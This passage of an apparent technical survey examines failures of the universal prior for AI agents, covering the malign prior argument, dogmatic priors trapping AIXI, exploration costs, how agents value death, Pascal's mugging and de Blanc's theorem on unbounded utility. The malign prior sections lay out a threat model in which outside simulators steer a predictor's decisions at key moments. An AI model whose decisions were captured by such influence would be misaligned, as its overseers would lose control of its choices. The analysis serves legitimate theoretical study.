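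Xu estimates some of these terms. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a rule for sampling one cell might take 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest, because the evidence for it comes from patterns that do much less than produce a civilisation. One pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game.

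Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the simulators, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses give a saving of 30 to 40 bits. The table uses 128 bits for U + C, an assumed 10 bits for W, and three values of S. Only the first value of S comes from Xu's figures, and the other two are assumptions.

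| Saving, S | Simulators' extra length | Odds, direct program to simulators' |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 98 bits | about 3 × 10^29 to 1 |
| 130 bits | 8 bits | 256 to 1 |
| 140 bits | −2 bits | 1 to 4 |

By Xu's own figures, then, the simulators lose badly. Xu reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing the 16 bytes with the megabyte or more of data that an agent would have before an important decision. But the direct program has to account for the same data, so the amount of data doesn't favour either side. As Xu says elsewhere, the simulators' universe only has to be simple relative to programs that predict equally well.

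The argument can still succeed if the simulators save another hundred bits or so on L. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains where part of this saving might come from. The direct program could have taken its data from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so it needs bits to specify a planet with a predictor on it. Simulators consider only such places. If one star in a trillion had people who used a universal prior, this restriction alone would save the simulators about 40 of the 75 bits needed to pick out the Sun.

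Vanessa Kosoy's review of Xu's piece emphasizes "bridge rules", which connect a physical world to an agent's observations. The direct program has to include a rule for how charges in a camera's circuits become the bits that the predictor receives. The simulators can work out this rule by studying the predictor. Nobody has counted the bits in such a rule, but it could easily take a few hundred, and the simulators' program might not need most of them.

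The result also depends on the agent's machine. Xu found programs for the Game of Life of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. A friend thought the shortest held only about 4 bytes of information. Xu used that one, reasoning that simulators would concentrate on people whose machines made the simulators' universe simple. If an agent's machine needed 32 bytes instead of 4, the simulators' hypothesis would be 224 bits longer, unless some other universe with life had a short program on that machine. Xu also mentions the defence of letting very precise historical data determine the choice of machine, so that simulators would have to reproduce that history before they knew which prior to target.

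Wyeth quotes a version of the attack, proposed by Wei Dai, that needs a shorter program because it describes the laws of physics only once. The simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and its inhabitants physically rebuild our planet, perhaps a trillion times, with hidden machinery that can intervene. Each copy has about the same weight as the original if its location and its universe's starting state take as long to describe as the original's.

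But the trillion copies don't simply multiply the total by a trillion, because under a self-delimiting code the weights of all the locations in a universe add up to at most 1, however many copies it contains. Rebuilding our planet therefore helps only if the copies occupy a larger share of the easily described places in their universe than our planet does in ours. A civilisation that had filled its universe might achieve that.

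### One bad prediction

Suppose the odds are 1 to 4, as in the last row of the table. At the decisive moment, the direct program predicts a 1 and the simulators broadcast a 0, so the agent gives the 1 a probability of 20%. When the 1 occurs, the agent loses only about 2.3 bits and rejects the simulators' program for good. But as with the grue rule, the agent has already made its decision by then, and in this case it did so with odds of 4 to 1 on the wrong outcome.

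When the odds are 256 to 1 against the simulators' hypothesis, they can sway the agent only if it has more than 256 times as much at stake under that hypothesis as under the direct one. They would consider this ratio when choosing when to act.

Wyeth expects the threat to fade with time. A program that includes an intervention has to specify when it happens, and only a few moments have short descriptions. As these pass without incident, the agent should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. But he adds that the complexity of later moments grows very slowly, so the fear could influence an agent for many years. In Wei Dai's version, the threat might not fade at all, because the simulators could end each simulation after intervening and start another from a copy in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

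### Simulating a predictor that no program can compute

The simulators live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior. If they run simulations to find people who use it, they will find only people who use approximations.

The simulators also face a timing problem. Suppose they find a predictor that assigns weight to programs by running them, including the program for the simulators' own universe. To simulate this predictor, they have to simulate themselves inside it. The inner copy runs more slowly than they do, so they will have made the relevant broadcast before the copy reaches it. They would have to work out what to send by reasoning about the predictor, without running it to the end.

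Neither difficulty makes influence impossible. An advertiser can change what people buy without simulating a single customer, and simulators might know enough about a predictor to mislead it. But relying on rough knowledge weakens the argument, because it may not be enough to reproduce a megabyte of someone's data exactly. Xu allows that the influence might not be worth the computation it requires, particularly if decisions in other universes depend on fine historical detail. People who build a practical predictor will probably also penalise slow programs, which would remove most of the weight of a program that has to run until life evolves.

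Simulators also can't observe which part of their universe the program reads. Nothing on the output tape affects their world, so they have to guess, and each wrong guess wastes effort. Using many channels at once helps, since the direct program has a similar handicap in that nobody designed our cameras to be easy for a program to find. Even so, the program may start printing long before anyone evolves, and a late starting time may take many bits to specify. Huge numbers sometimes have short descriptions, but the time also has to fall when the simulators are ready. Wyeth credits this point to the researcher Abram Demski. A program could wait for intelligent life to appear before it starts to read, but it would then need a definition of intelligence, which Wyeth points out it could use to find our predictor directly.

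This suggests a further rival to the simulators. If they save bits by considering only important decisions, a program containing no agents with plans of their own can save the same bits by stating that restriction outright. Such a program has to describe the universal prior in its own language, which may take more bits than describing a simple universe. Tromp's interpreter for binary lambda calculus, for example, takes a little over 200 bits, while Xu's guess for the Game of Life with a civilisation and a channel is 128. Because the two figures come from different languages and Xu's is a guess, they don't show which program would be shorter.

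### Would rival simulators cancel out?

Different civilisations would want different things. If as many pushed an agent towards an act as away from it, their efforts might cancel out, and they could foresee this and not try. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may outweigh all the others on a given machine. Few civilisations may care about any particular decision. A hundred equally strong rivals could also agree that each will act with probability 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the gains on average.

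Agreements between civilisations that can never communicate are speculative, but cancellation wouldn't restore the correct odds anyway. If simulators have 80% of the weight and split evenly between predicting 0 and predicting 1, an outcome that the direct program predicts with certainty gets a probability of only 60%. The cancellation reply therefore works only if the simulators give up or all decide to predict honestly.

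### An agent that doesn't expect to be in the world

Wyeth used to think this was not an attack. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives substantial weight to a simulation, perhaps we should too, and an agent that responds to the possibility is just responding to its evidence. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. The universal prior does not include the assumption that its predictions are computed inside the world being predicted. It therefore assigns low probability to receiving data from a sensor attached to a predictor, and simulators who care only about predictors can explain this coincidence. A person who already knows that they are a thinking being on a planet has no such coincidence to explain.

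Related failures affect AIXI, which also treats itself as separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state these failures precisely and prove that they occur.

If this diagnosis is right, the simulators' advantage comes from information that the agent has but the prior leaves out. One could put a description of the predictor and its sensor on the oracle tape of Ebtekar and colleagues. The direct program could then use it to locate the sensor in few bits. The simulators would lose much of their advantage, and their program would still need bits to specify their own universe. They could still save bits on the choice between versions of the prior, but on Xu's figures that saving is too small to matter by itself.

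Wyeth now says that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". But he thinks the simulators' universe would start with no great advantage and lose weight over time, and he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. He lists requirements that support this guess: the other universe must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about universes they can never visit. Each requirement adds to U or W, and the argument has room for perhaps a few hundred more bits.

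### Probability and stakes in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In his story, people ask a truthful machine whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with aliens or of having given in to them. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the machine reasons that it is probably in a short simulation of this moment, because such simulations take little computation. It also reasons that the most likely simulators share the aliens' values and will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

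Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for a probability when the decision depends on expected value. In the real world, the choice may determine the future of many planets, whereas in a simulation that takes little computing power, it affects very little. Suppose the simulation is four times as probable, but the stakes in the real world are a million times as large. Multiplying probability by stakes gives a ratio of 4 to 1,000,000 in favor of the real world, so the agent should act as if it were there. In this case, weighing the stakes keeps the simulation hypothesis from misleading the agent.

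The protection depends on what the agent values. The original AIXI values a reward signal equally whether it is simulated or real, so it would not discount simulations in this way. Even an agent that cares about the world beyond its inputs could lose the protection if simulators offered rewards in their own universe. Matolcsi allows that these rewards might be very large, but expects the real world to have more at stake overall. That seems reasonable for simulators who run small simulations with limited resources, but the prior also includes universes far larger than ours.

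### What would settle the disagreement

The debate has been informal. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the latest being Wyeth's. The main open question is whether S exceeds U + C + W on a particular machine, and so far people have answered it with rough guesses.

Writing the programs could narrow the gap. A short program for a camera's bridge rule would limit one of the simulators' largest possible savings. A small pattern in a simple universe, if shown to lead to something like evolution, would make Xu's 128 bits more believable. To prove the prior malign, one would also have to show that the inhabitants could identify a channel and reproduce our data without computing the predictor. Proving it safe is harder, because that requires an upper limit on the combined weight of all such universes, and writing programs can only show that complexities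 are low. Until someone finds such a limit, an agent that acts on the prior can't exclude the simulators, and whether they affect its choice depends on how much they can put at stake.

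## If the stakes are bounded, does acting on the prior go well?

An unlikely hypothesis can determine what an agent does only if enough is at stake under it, so a limit on the stakes should protect the agent. AIXI has such a limit in the version that Leike and Hutter study. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent values a future by a weighted average of its rewards, in which very distant steps count for almost nothing, so the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can then change the difference in expected value between two acts by at most a millionth, which affects the choice only if the acts are otherwise almost tied.

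Bounding the stakes does not protect against a false hypothesis with a high prior probability, and by the mixing lemma any admissible hypothesis has a high prior probability on some machine. A predictor soon recovers from such a prior, but AIXI may never recover.

### Learning only from the acts one takes

The predictor that trusted the grue rule discovered its mistake because someone dug up the next emerald regardless of the prediction. But an agent's own actions partly determine what it sees. Suppose an agent has two levers, and the left one pays 0.4 per pull. The agent is 95% sure that pulling the right lever pays nothing and jams both levers permanently, and 5% sure that the right lever pays 1 per pull. The expected payoff from the right lever is therefore 0.05 per pull, so the agent pulls left. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.4 it receives, so after a million pulls the odds are still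 19 to 1 in favor of jamming, even if the right lever would have paid 1 every time.

The example depends on the jam. Without it, an agent with at least 13 pulls left would do better to test the right lever once, because it would probably lose only 0.4 on the test and might gain 0.6 on every pull. An agent can hold a false belief for ever if it thinks that testing the belief would do permanent damage.

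AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the true value with probability one, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow may stay wrong. Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI falls short of the best achievable value in some computable environments, even in the long run. This is why the invariance theorem for prediction has no counterpart for action. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors to a predictor's total, but an agent with the wrong machine can keep losing at every step.

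### The dogmatic prior

A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. For any policy π that a program can compute, however foolish, we can define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent's actions agree with π. After the first action that departs from π, ν produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

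A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approximate ξ and compute π. So ν is admissible, and the mixing lemma makes the following a universal mixture for any small positive ε:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The prior odds of ν against ξ are 1 to ε. As long as the agent follows π, both give its history exactly the same probability, so the odds never move. The agent's belief in ν is

1 / (1 + ε)

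before its first action and after its billionth.

Take ε = 0.01. The punishing environment ν retains a weight of 1/1.01, or about 99%, and ξ retains the remaining 0.99%. After a departure from π, the reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the expected value of departing is at most about 0.0099. Following π has the same value under both. The agent therefore follows π whenever the value of π under ξ is more than 0.01.

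Suppose that under ξ, π has an expected value of 0.02 and some other policy has 0.9. An agent with the prior ξ would switch to the other policy. With ξ′, switching is worth only 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009, so the agent stays with π and its 0.02. It considers leaving only if the expected value of π falls below 0.01, when it has very little to lose.

The table compares the effect on action with the effect on prediction. The last column follows from dominance, since ξ′ is at least ε/2 times ξ.

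| ε | Lasting belief in the punishing environment | Most that a departure can be worth | Most that a predictor can lose against ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.091 | 4.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.0099 | 7.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 11.0 bits |

In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy also averages 1/3, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from guessing by coin toss.

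They also show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π as closely as we like. Distant rewards have almost no weight, so only the first k steps matter, for some large k. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π's expected future reward is above zero after each of them, so we can set ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for k steps and earns almost exactly what π earns in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal mixture under which that policy is the only optimal one.

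Leike later proved a version for sets of hypotheses that don't include the mixture itself. The proof pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but punishes any departure from it, and gives the twin far more weight. The problem can therefore affect any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include such twins, not just AIXI. Leike and Hutter mention one important class that excludes such twins, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In this class, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon grows without limit approaches the best achievable value.

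The theorem shows that bad machines exist, but not that they are common. On a machine that nobody has rigged, "departures from π earn 0 for ever" probably takes about as many bits to encode as "departures from π earn 1 for ever", so the two hypotheses should roughly offset each other. Relying on this requires a way to recognise rigged machines, but the dogmatic machine can pass a test for short translators.

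More careful calculation wouldn't help the agent either, because the fault must lie in its prior. Given its probabilities, the agent correctly weighs the value of exploring against the danger, and it would be right to obey if hell were real.

### An agent that stays in the corner

*AIXIjs* (Aslanides 2016), a master's thesis with accompanying software, tested a small Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior. Its standard test world is a 10 by 10 grid in which one tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 75% at each step the agent spends there. A typical run lasts 200 steps.

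In Aslanides's test, the agent started in a corner and assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring tiles being traps. A trap would bring a penalty of 5 at every later step, while waiting in the corner brought a penalty of 1. The world contained no traps, but the agent never moved, so it collected no positive reward in the whole simulation.

The reward tile yields an average of 75 per step. Even if a safe first move had led straight to that tile, an agent more than 95% sure of a trap would have had a higher expected reward from waiting. The simulated agent had a short planning horizon and far fewer hypotheses than AIXI, so the run illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it.

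### When every act looks equally good

Another rigged machine leaves the agent with no preferences. Suppose the agent can press button 0 or button 1 and cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the new machine begins with a key of m bits. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's button for the other one. The rest of the program runs on an ordinary universal machine, which receives the altered presses.

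All keys are equally likely under a random tape, so the agent might as well be using a panel that someone rewires by a coin toss before each press. Each step has its own key bit, and learning the earlier bits doesn't help predict the next. The agent's choice of buttons therefore doesn't change the probability of any series of observations. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this prior the indifference prior.

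This machine is much easier to reject than the dogmatic one. It needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps, so a modest limit on translator length would exclude it. It may also predict badly, because every program is longer than m bits and the usual limit on wrong guesses therefore doesn't restrict how many it makes during the agent's life.

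### Standards that depend on the machine, or exclude nothing

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that walks in circles forever. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has this property, but because every policy has it, the proof doesn't give AIXI's defenders a sense in which it is the best agent on any machine.

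Their proof takes a policy π and any rival that supposedly beats it. The two must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it doesn't beat π everywhere. The environment is computable even if π is not, because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. It is also so simple that much smaller classes of environments contain it.

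A more demanding standard is the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the reward π is expected to earn in it, on the scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is the score of an agent that tries to earn as little as possible. This happens when AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a policy that earns almost nothing.

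Someone could also choose the measure so that an unchanged AIXI scores badly. They could give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine makes its score nearly the highest possible.

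*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Because each reference machine produces its own ordering of agents, the continuum can be useful for ordering them once people have agreed on a machine, but it can't justify the choice of machine.

### What exploration costs

Weak asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on the choice of machine. A policy meets it if, in every computable environment, the time-averaged gap between its expected future reward and the highest it could still achieve goes to zero. No policy can guarantee that the gap itself goes to zero. AIXI does not meet this standard, but some agents that explore more do.

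*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys several of them. BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore, acts like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a set amount by exploring. It then explores for a whole planning period without regard to reward. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then draws again. If an agent with the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01 drew between ν and ξ in this way, it would act on ξ about once in every 100 draws. It would eventually leave π, and unless hell was real, the first reward above zero it received after that would refute ν.

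The standard is weak because it compares an agent only with what it "could still earn". An agent that walks into a permanent trap can earn nothing afterwards, so from then on its gap is zero and it meets the standard perfectly. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. If the agent expects to earn 0.5 by following π and is 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell, a forced departure lowers its expected reward by at least 0.49 by its own estimate. An adviser who knew the prior was rigged would recommend the departure, but the agent has no way to tell whether its own belief about hell is right.

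*A Model-Free Universal AI* analyses a cruder method, in which the agent acts at random on a small, fixed fraction of its steps. In the long run, the agent gets within some margin of the best achievable value. The margin depends on the exploration rate and doesn't disappear, because the random actions never stop. At a rate of 1%, an agent that spends 1,000 steps beside a cliff acts at random about ten times.

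An optimistic agent judges each act by the most favourable hypothesis that it still takes seriously. It would leave the corner immediately, because under some hypothesis the neighbouring tile is safe and leads to the prize. But in some computable environment, jumping off the cliff earns a reward of 1 for ever, so optimism works only with a restricted list of hypotheses, and choosing that list brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

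Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and value information instead. One kind values the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In one of Aslanides's experiments, it visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps, over 50 runs. Two other kinds, which seek observations they consider improbable, visited 86.9% and 72.7%. These two can stay indefinitely at a tile that shows random symbols, because every symbol is improbable. The first kind eventually has no incentive to stay there, but it has none to stay at the tile that gives a reward of 100 either.

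Thompson sampling did worse in these grids than the ordinary Bayesian agent, although only Thompson sampling has the long-run guarantee. In 50 runs, it never found the reward tile before step 50. It tended to pick a tile and wait there for a full planning period, even though four steps without a reward were enough to rule the tile out with more than 99% confidence. Aslanides and colleagues found that the difference narrowed when both agents had the same computing time. These grids had no permanent traps, so we can learn little from them about the most serious danger of exploring.

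### What is the missing probability worth?

Even with a sensible machine and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on the universal prior must decide how to treat the probability that a semimeasure leaves out. A forecaster can usually ignore this missing probability, but an agent has to assign a utility to histories that stop.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it sees and does nothing. The paper proves that AIXI's usual formula makes death equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. Death is therefore as bad as the worst possible life if rewards range from 0 to 1, and as good as the best possible life if they range from −1 to 0.

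Subtracting 1 from every reward normally changes no decision, because it lowers the value of every act equally. Here, though, the value of death stays at 0. Suppose one act gives a reward of 0.3 at every step and another means certain death. The agent prefers the first, since 0.3 is above 0. After the subtraction, the first act gives a reward of −0.7 at every step, so the agent prefers to die.

The dogmatic prior works just as well if ν stops producing output after a departure, because stopping and hell are both worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the effect of this belief. With ε = 0.01, a departure is then worth at least −0.0099, close to the best possible value, so the agent has a strong reason to leave π at once. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might make a dangerously capable AI system shut itself down, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be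 dangerous too.

They also find that AIXI becomes too confident that it will survive the risks it actually runs. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at each step, and a second makes the same predictions except that the agent always survives. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 0.9, so after 44 steps they have fallen by a factor of about 100. Nothing the agent sees can raise them again, because only its death would favor the first hypothesis over the second. As time passes, AIXI's estimate of the risk on its own path goes to zero whatever the true risk is, while its estimate of the risk from a cliff it has never approached can stay as high as ever.

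*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death, and proposes treating it as ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations, and values an act by the worst of them. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the result is the same as if the missing probability were treated as a chance of death. Otherwise the two readings can give different results.

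In the paper's example, one action always pays 1. The other pays 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Since 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation after a stop still pays 1 a step. A third treatment, Solomonoff's rescaling, ignores the stops altogether. The three give these values:

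| Treatment of the missing probability | Always take the first action | Always take the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The three agents have the same prior and the same rewards, but the one that interprets a stop as death takes the safe action, while the other two take the risky one.

The ignorance reading has two advantages. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change which action the agent prefers, since the worst continuation shifts by the same amount. For suitable non-negative utilities, a program can also approximate the resulting values from below, which is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards are negative. But the paper acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst. An agent that expected the best continuation instead would value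 the second action at 2. Bounding the rewards limits how much a stopped history can matter, but the agent still has to choose a value for it between the worst and the best reward.

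## What happens to expected utility when the stakes have no limit?

When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a hypothesis can change the value of an act by at most the hypothesis's probability. Many people's values have no such limit. Someone who thinks that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, and so on for any number of lives, has an unbounded utility function, meaning that for any outcome and any amount, some possible outcome is better by at least that amount. If an agent combines such values with the universal prior, its decisions depend mainly on absurd hypotheses, and the sums that should rank its options no longer have finite values.

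### A stranger who wants five dollars

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger, by contrast, threatens only a finite number of people.

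A world in which the threat is true takes a long description. Our universe has to be a simulation, a computer outside it has to be able to run enormous programs, and the stranger needs a link to whoever operates that computer. Yudkowsky accepts that the threat is therefore far less probable than its short English wording suggests. But the universal prior penalises only the length of a program, not its running time or memory, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the length of the description.

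The much smaller number 3↑↑4 is already large enough to show the problem. It equals 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987. Multiplying that exponent by the base-10 logarithm of 3, about 0.4771, shows that 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a prior mass of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. The expected number of deaths is then

10^−301 × 3↑↑4

Multiplying by 10^−301 removes 301 digits from a number with 3.6 trillion of them. If the agent also has evidence that makes the story a billion times less likely, that removes nine more. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability that starts with as many zeros as the Bible has characters, which would remove a few million digits, or about one digit in every million. Even if the five dollars could otherwise save everyone on Earth, the number of lives saved would have only ten digits.

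The story would be improbable enough to offset 3↑↑4 deaths only if its shortest program were about 12 trillion bits (1.5 terabytes) long, but a program that calculates 3↑↑4 takes a few lines.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend paying the mugger, and says he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. A person can ignore the mugger, but Yudkowsky worries that an AI built to approximate Solomonoff's method would multiply the stakes by their probability and act on the result.

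### The same problem without a mugger

The universal prior gives these hypotheses some probability whether or not anyone makes a threat. Under one, 3↑↑4 people will die if the agent drinks tea this morning, and under another, they will die if it drinks coffee. In a dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), the mugger points out that anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is the mugger in disguise, and hand over a wallet just in case.

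Suppose the tea and coffee hypotheses each have a probability of about 10^−301, and the two probabilities first differ at the millionth decimal place. Multiplying a difference of 10^−1,000,000 by 3↑↑4 still gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. If these were the only such hypotheses, that difference would determine which drink the agent should choose, and taste, health and price would have no effect. Since nobody can compute the universal prior to a million decimal places, the agent couldn't find out which drink it should prefer.

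Other hypotheses involve 3↑↑5 people. Their programs are hardly any longer, so these hypotheses outweigh everything the agent has worked out about 3↑↑4 people. Hypotheses about 3↑↑6 people outweigh those in turn. However many hypotheses the agent includes, the rest are never too small to matter.

### A total that grows without end

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished web essay, turns this into a short calculation. The essay describes a family of programs, one for each whole number m. Each program contains a stored copy of everything the agent has observed, plays it back, and then simulates a long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. The programs differ only in m. If the shared part takes C bits, the bound on K(m) gives program m a prior mass of at least about

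2^−C / (m · (log m)²)

The arrows make the result dramatic, but m² happy lives would be enough. If utility counts lives, program m then contributes at least about

2^−C · m / (log m)²

C may be enormous, because it includes the agent's whole record, but it is the same for every m. The contributions therefore eventually exceed 1 and keep growing, so their total is infinite. The agent can't use its record to rule out any of these programs, because they all reproduce it exactly.

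The essay assumes that a thousand copies of a life are worth a thousand times as much as one. Someone who rejects this still faces the problem if some other family of describable worlds has values that provably rise without limit.

### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc proved in 2007 that every unbounded computable utility function runs into this problem, even under priors that penalise long programs much more heavily. In his model, the agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and receives whole numbers back. It has already tried some inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one, k. The theorem assumes that:

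- every computable function that fits the record has a positive probability;
- a computable function p̄ gives a positive number for each program n, and this number is never higher than the probability of the hypothesis that program n computes, if it computes one;
- the utility U of an output is computable and unbounded.

The universal prior meets the second condition even though K is uncomputable, because the bound on K(n) lets us use a small enough multiple of 1/(n · (log n)²) as p̄(n).

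The proof relies on de Blanc's function B, where B(x) is the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives on input k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

The next step converts any program n into a hypothesis G(n) with a large payoff. On inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) repeats the recorded outputs. On any other input, it runs program n on k to get a number b, then checks the outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one whose utility has an absolute value of at least b. The search ends because U is unbounded. So whenever program n finishes on k, G(n) is a computable function that fits the record and has positive probability.

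Writing G(n) from n is a mechanical task, so a program can also compute p̄(G(n)). Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) for any n up to x, rounded up. Then q is computable, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, let u be the program, numbered j or lower, whose output is B(j). If G(u) is true, the size of the agent's utility is at least

B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/p̄(G(u)) ≥ 1/(probability of G(u))

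Multiplying that utility by the probability of G(u) gives a term of size at least 1. Because B grows without limit, infinitely many hypotheses give such terms. The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero, so this series doesn't converge, and input k has no finite expected utility. The same argument works for every untried input.

A steeper penalty doesn't help if a program can compute a lower bound on the probabilities, because some hypothesis will then have a payoff, calculated from that bound, large enough to outweigh its low probability. If the utility function is bounded, however, the series always converges. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities under such priors if and only if it is bounded.

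A forum post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the theorem with a list of hypotheses whose utilities grow more slowly than their probabilities shrink. Hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i and gives a utility of at most 2^i, so it contributes at most 3/2^i to expected utility, and the total is at most 3. The arithmetic is correct, but the list leaves out most of the computable functions that fit the record. One reader pointed out that an agent could escape the theorem this way only by giving zero probability to hypotheses such as "the laws of physics hold on every day except October 21, 2011".

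Another reader thought it easy to "oversell" the theorem, because so much depends on the function p̄. That function has to give a positive number even for programs that never finish, and no program can reliably tell those apart from the rest. This is a fair point about how far the result extends, since a prior without a bound like p̄ could give far less probability to hypotheses with huge payoffs. The theorem does apply to the universal prior, which has such a bound.

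### Agents that act again and again

In the 2007 model, the agent chooses a single input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that, like AIXI, alternate between acting and observing forever. The utility function is defined on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It doesn't have to be computable, but for every number m, some finite series of perceptions must guarantee a utility of at least m, and a program must be able to confirm the guarantee.

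For example, suppose the agent's utility is the number of ones it sees before its first zero, or 0 if no zero ever comes. If it sees ten ones and then a zero, its utility is 10 whatever comes later, and a longer run of ones before the first zero gives a higher utility.

Given any target m, a program can search all finite series of perceptions until it finds one with a guarantee of at least m. De Blanc uses this search to build environments that reproduce the record so far and then show the agent such a series. As in the earlier proof, for infinitely many of these environments the utility is large enough to outweigh the low probability. The series doesn't depend on what the agent does, so these environments contribute to the expected utility of every policy. Experience doesn't reduce their contributions, because each environment was certain to produce the record, and Bayes' rule therefore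 can't lower its probability.

If the guarantees have no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined. If the utility function is unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If the utility function is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

This doesn't contradict the proof in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. That model has only finitely many actions and observations at each step, so any continuous function on its histories is bounded. The count of ones is not continuous, because an endless run of ones has a utility of 0, while histories with longer and longer runs of ones before the first zero have higher and higher utilities.

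De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves.

### Infinite and undefined expectations

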